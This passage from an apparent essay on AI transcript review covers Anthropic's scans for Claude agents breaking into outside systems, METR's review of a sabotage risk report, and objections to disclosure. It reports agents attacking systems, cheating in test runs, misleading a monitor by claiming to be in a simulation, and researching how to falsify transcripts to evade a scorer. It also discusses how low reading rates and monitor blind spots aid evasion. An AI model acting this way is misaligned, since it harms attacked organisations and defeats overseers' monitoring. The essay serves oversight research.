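"Not given" means that Anthropic's descriptions of the two scans do not include the figure. People certainly read some transcripts, since Anthropic says it analysed the incidents mainly by reading the agents' actions and reasoning. But outsiders can't tell whether Claude passed ten transcripts to people or 10,000, or how many of them the reviewers rejected. Anthropic had to use a model, because reading all 9.2 million transcripts at 40 minutes each would take about 6 million hours. Publishing a count of the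 transcripts the model passed on would have taken very little work.

The missing count of logged transcripts matters most, because the July mistake happened between logging and scanning, and the software could not flag transcripts it was never given. The wider scan makes a repeat much less likely. Its frame included all the transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, along with "many non-cyber evaluations", training environments, the logs of subordinate agents "and more". The quoted phrases don't specify which evaluations were left out. The four incidents also exclude the one that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests of Mythos 5, so four is not the total number of known break-ins by Claude.

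Most people would want to know the share of runs with open internet access in which the agent attacked someone. This can't be calculated because the description of the wider scan does not give the number of runs with open access. Dividing seven runs by 481 million transcripts, which gives about one in 69 million, would be a mistake. A single run can produce several transcripts if the agent delegates work to others, and many of the transcripts come from environments where an agent could not have reached the internet.

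The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, particularly because the reasoning in the Mythos 5 run had misled a different monitor. But four incidents are too few to show how many others the scan might have missed. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, the 95% lower limit on the scan's sensitivity would be only 47%, and they were not a random sample, because Anthropic's earlier searches had already found all four.

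Reading a random sample would not settle the question either. If reviewers read 1,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage excluded and found nothing, the upper limit on missed cases would still be about 1.4 million. Network records would be a better check, because an agent that reached a real outside system must have sent traffic to it. Anthropic acknowledged in its July account that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

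The scan therefore supports this claim: "We searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched. We have confirmed four incidents in seven runs. We have not estimated how many the search missed, and we are not reporting less severe cases." This is close to what Anthropic wrote. The scan cannot support the claim that Claude has broken into outside systems only four times.

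Anthropic was more open about its change of interpretation. In July it argued that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It also added a dated note correcting two details, including how many systems one model had entered. Transcript reviewers should record changes to their verdicts in the same way.

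### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

Outside reviewers can ask for counts that a company has not published. In early 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage important work. METR rated the "adequacy of information" as sufficient for all 14 claims it assessed this way, but found significant issues with the reasoning behind seven of 15 claims.

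METR based its "sufficient" rating on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and whether sharing more information could easily resolve any ambiguity, not on whether people had read enough transcripts. A company could therefore pass by explaining clearly that a model had graded everything. METR separately recommended that people should ideally check the accuracy of AI systems' judgements in important reviews, and that companies should use several different models so that one model's blind spot matters less.

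The number of transcripts scanned needs its own line because a scan can fail to run on some of them. Anthropic scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that these did not look more worrying than the rest in a basic check by people. METR says the check substantially reduced its uncertainty. In the example, a 4% failure rate would leave 4,000 logged transcripts unscanned. These would contain about eight real cases if the failures were random, and more if the scan tended to fail on long or unusual runs.

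METR also recommended expanding Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to closer to 100%. If the monitor in the example scanned a random 10% of the transcripts, it would flag about 16 real cases. A reader who didn't know that it scanned only 10% would think those 16 were nearly all the real cases, although the full set contains 200.

Reports on transcript review should give reviewers' original verdicts as well as their final ones. Anthropic's evidence about the model's abilities included a staff survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR was unsure how much the follow-up had pressed them to do so. "0 of 16" may be right, but "5 of 16, then 0 of 16 after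 follow-up" lets readers judge the result for themselves.

METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report. Anthropic revised the report after seeing the first version, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) recommends the first version, which covers the report as METR originally received it.

METR reports finding five runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, but does not give the total number of runs alongside these counts. It warns that it used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models, so the counts are poor evidence that Opus 4.6 cheats four times as often.

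### Objections to disclosure

Companies may object that transcripts contain private data and that even totals can be commercially sensitive. OpenAI redacted some quantitative details from METR's account of the Hugging Face incident on these grounds, so METR wrote that OpenAI had launched "at least tens of thousands" of agents. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR paraphrased the others.

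Rounded totals do little harm to a report on coverage, because a team can publish its main results without any totals. If 10% of flags are high-scoring and 70% of those are real, while 10% of the other flags are real, precision is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 16%. If reviewers find no cases in 600 random unflagged transcripts, the upper limit on the share of unflagged transcripts that contain a case is about 0.5%, however many transcripts there are. If the report also states that the monitor flags 1% of transcripts, readers can calculate a lower limit on its sensitivity.

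Teams should not round small counts. If a company found no cases among the 600 but reported "fewer than five", readers would have to allow for four, and the upper limit would triple to about 1.5%. If a small count could identify a customer, the company can combine it with counts from other periods or products and say that it has done so.

An outside reviewer can check exact figures that the public does not see. METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions from the sabotage report. It considered their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted passages affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found that publishing the five passages would not have improved public understanding much, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one.

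This works only as well as the reviewer's access allows. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August risk report, they saw only Anthropic's internal version of it, and Anthropic could veto publication. Reviewers with that access can notice that a count is missing but can't recount the transcripts. That October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported much broader access for METR. METR also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. It disclosed that in the Hugging Face investigation it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

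Better access for reviewers does not always give the public better evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered, and tabulate what it could and could not discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold transcripts and technical details, but not the number of transcripts people read, since a competitor would learn very little from that number.

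Some details need to be withheld only temporarily, and the counts can be published immediately. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript soon after its July announcement. To protect the organisations that its models had attacked, it held back the others until it was "able" to release them. A promise like this would be easier to check if it included a date or a condition, such as the victims having repaired their systems.

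The time required is a weaker objection to reporting than to reading transcripts. The example's review takes about 750 hours with second and third opinions, or nearly 19 weeks for one person, while filling in the table might take an afternoon if the team kept records as it went. The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could scan transcripts on Anthropic's scale, but a smaller developer has fewer to scan. The objection is valid for the unflagged sample, which takes 400 of the 750 hours and, when the behaviour is rare, gives only a loose limit on what the monitor missed. A small team may reasonably skip this sample if the team writes "none" in the table and makes no claim about the monitor's sensitivity.

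Some evidence supports the objection that disclosure helps people or agents evade the monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had read the published paper about their benchmark and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. METR found that this belief drove the agents to research how to falsify transcripts. OpenAI had not used that check, but the agents had planned around what they thought a reviewer would look for.

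Most of the minimum report gives an evader little help. Knowing that people read a random 600 unflagged transcripts does not reveal which ones they will read next time. The team should publish the random seed only after reviewers finish reading, and use a new one for each review. It can publish a version number for the monitor, so that readers can see when the monitor changes, but show the exact threshold and instructions only to an outside reviewer.

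Two parts of the objection remain despite these precautions. A low reading rate may encourage someone who already knows how to avoid being flagged, because at 0.6% the chance that a person reads a given transcript is only one in 165. Reporting the rate months after the period has ended reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Descriptions of what a monitor misses are more dangerous. While still working on a fix, Anthropic disclosed that an agent's claim to be in a simulation could mislead one of its monitors, but it had already added another monitor aimed at such incidents. A company without a second safeguard would have good reason to fix the fault before describing it. In the meantime, it could still publish how many cases the monitor missed.
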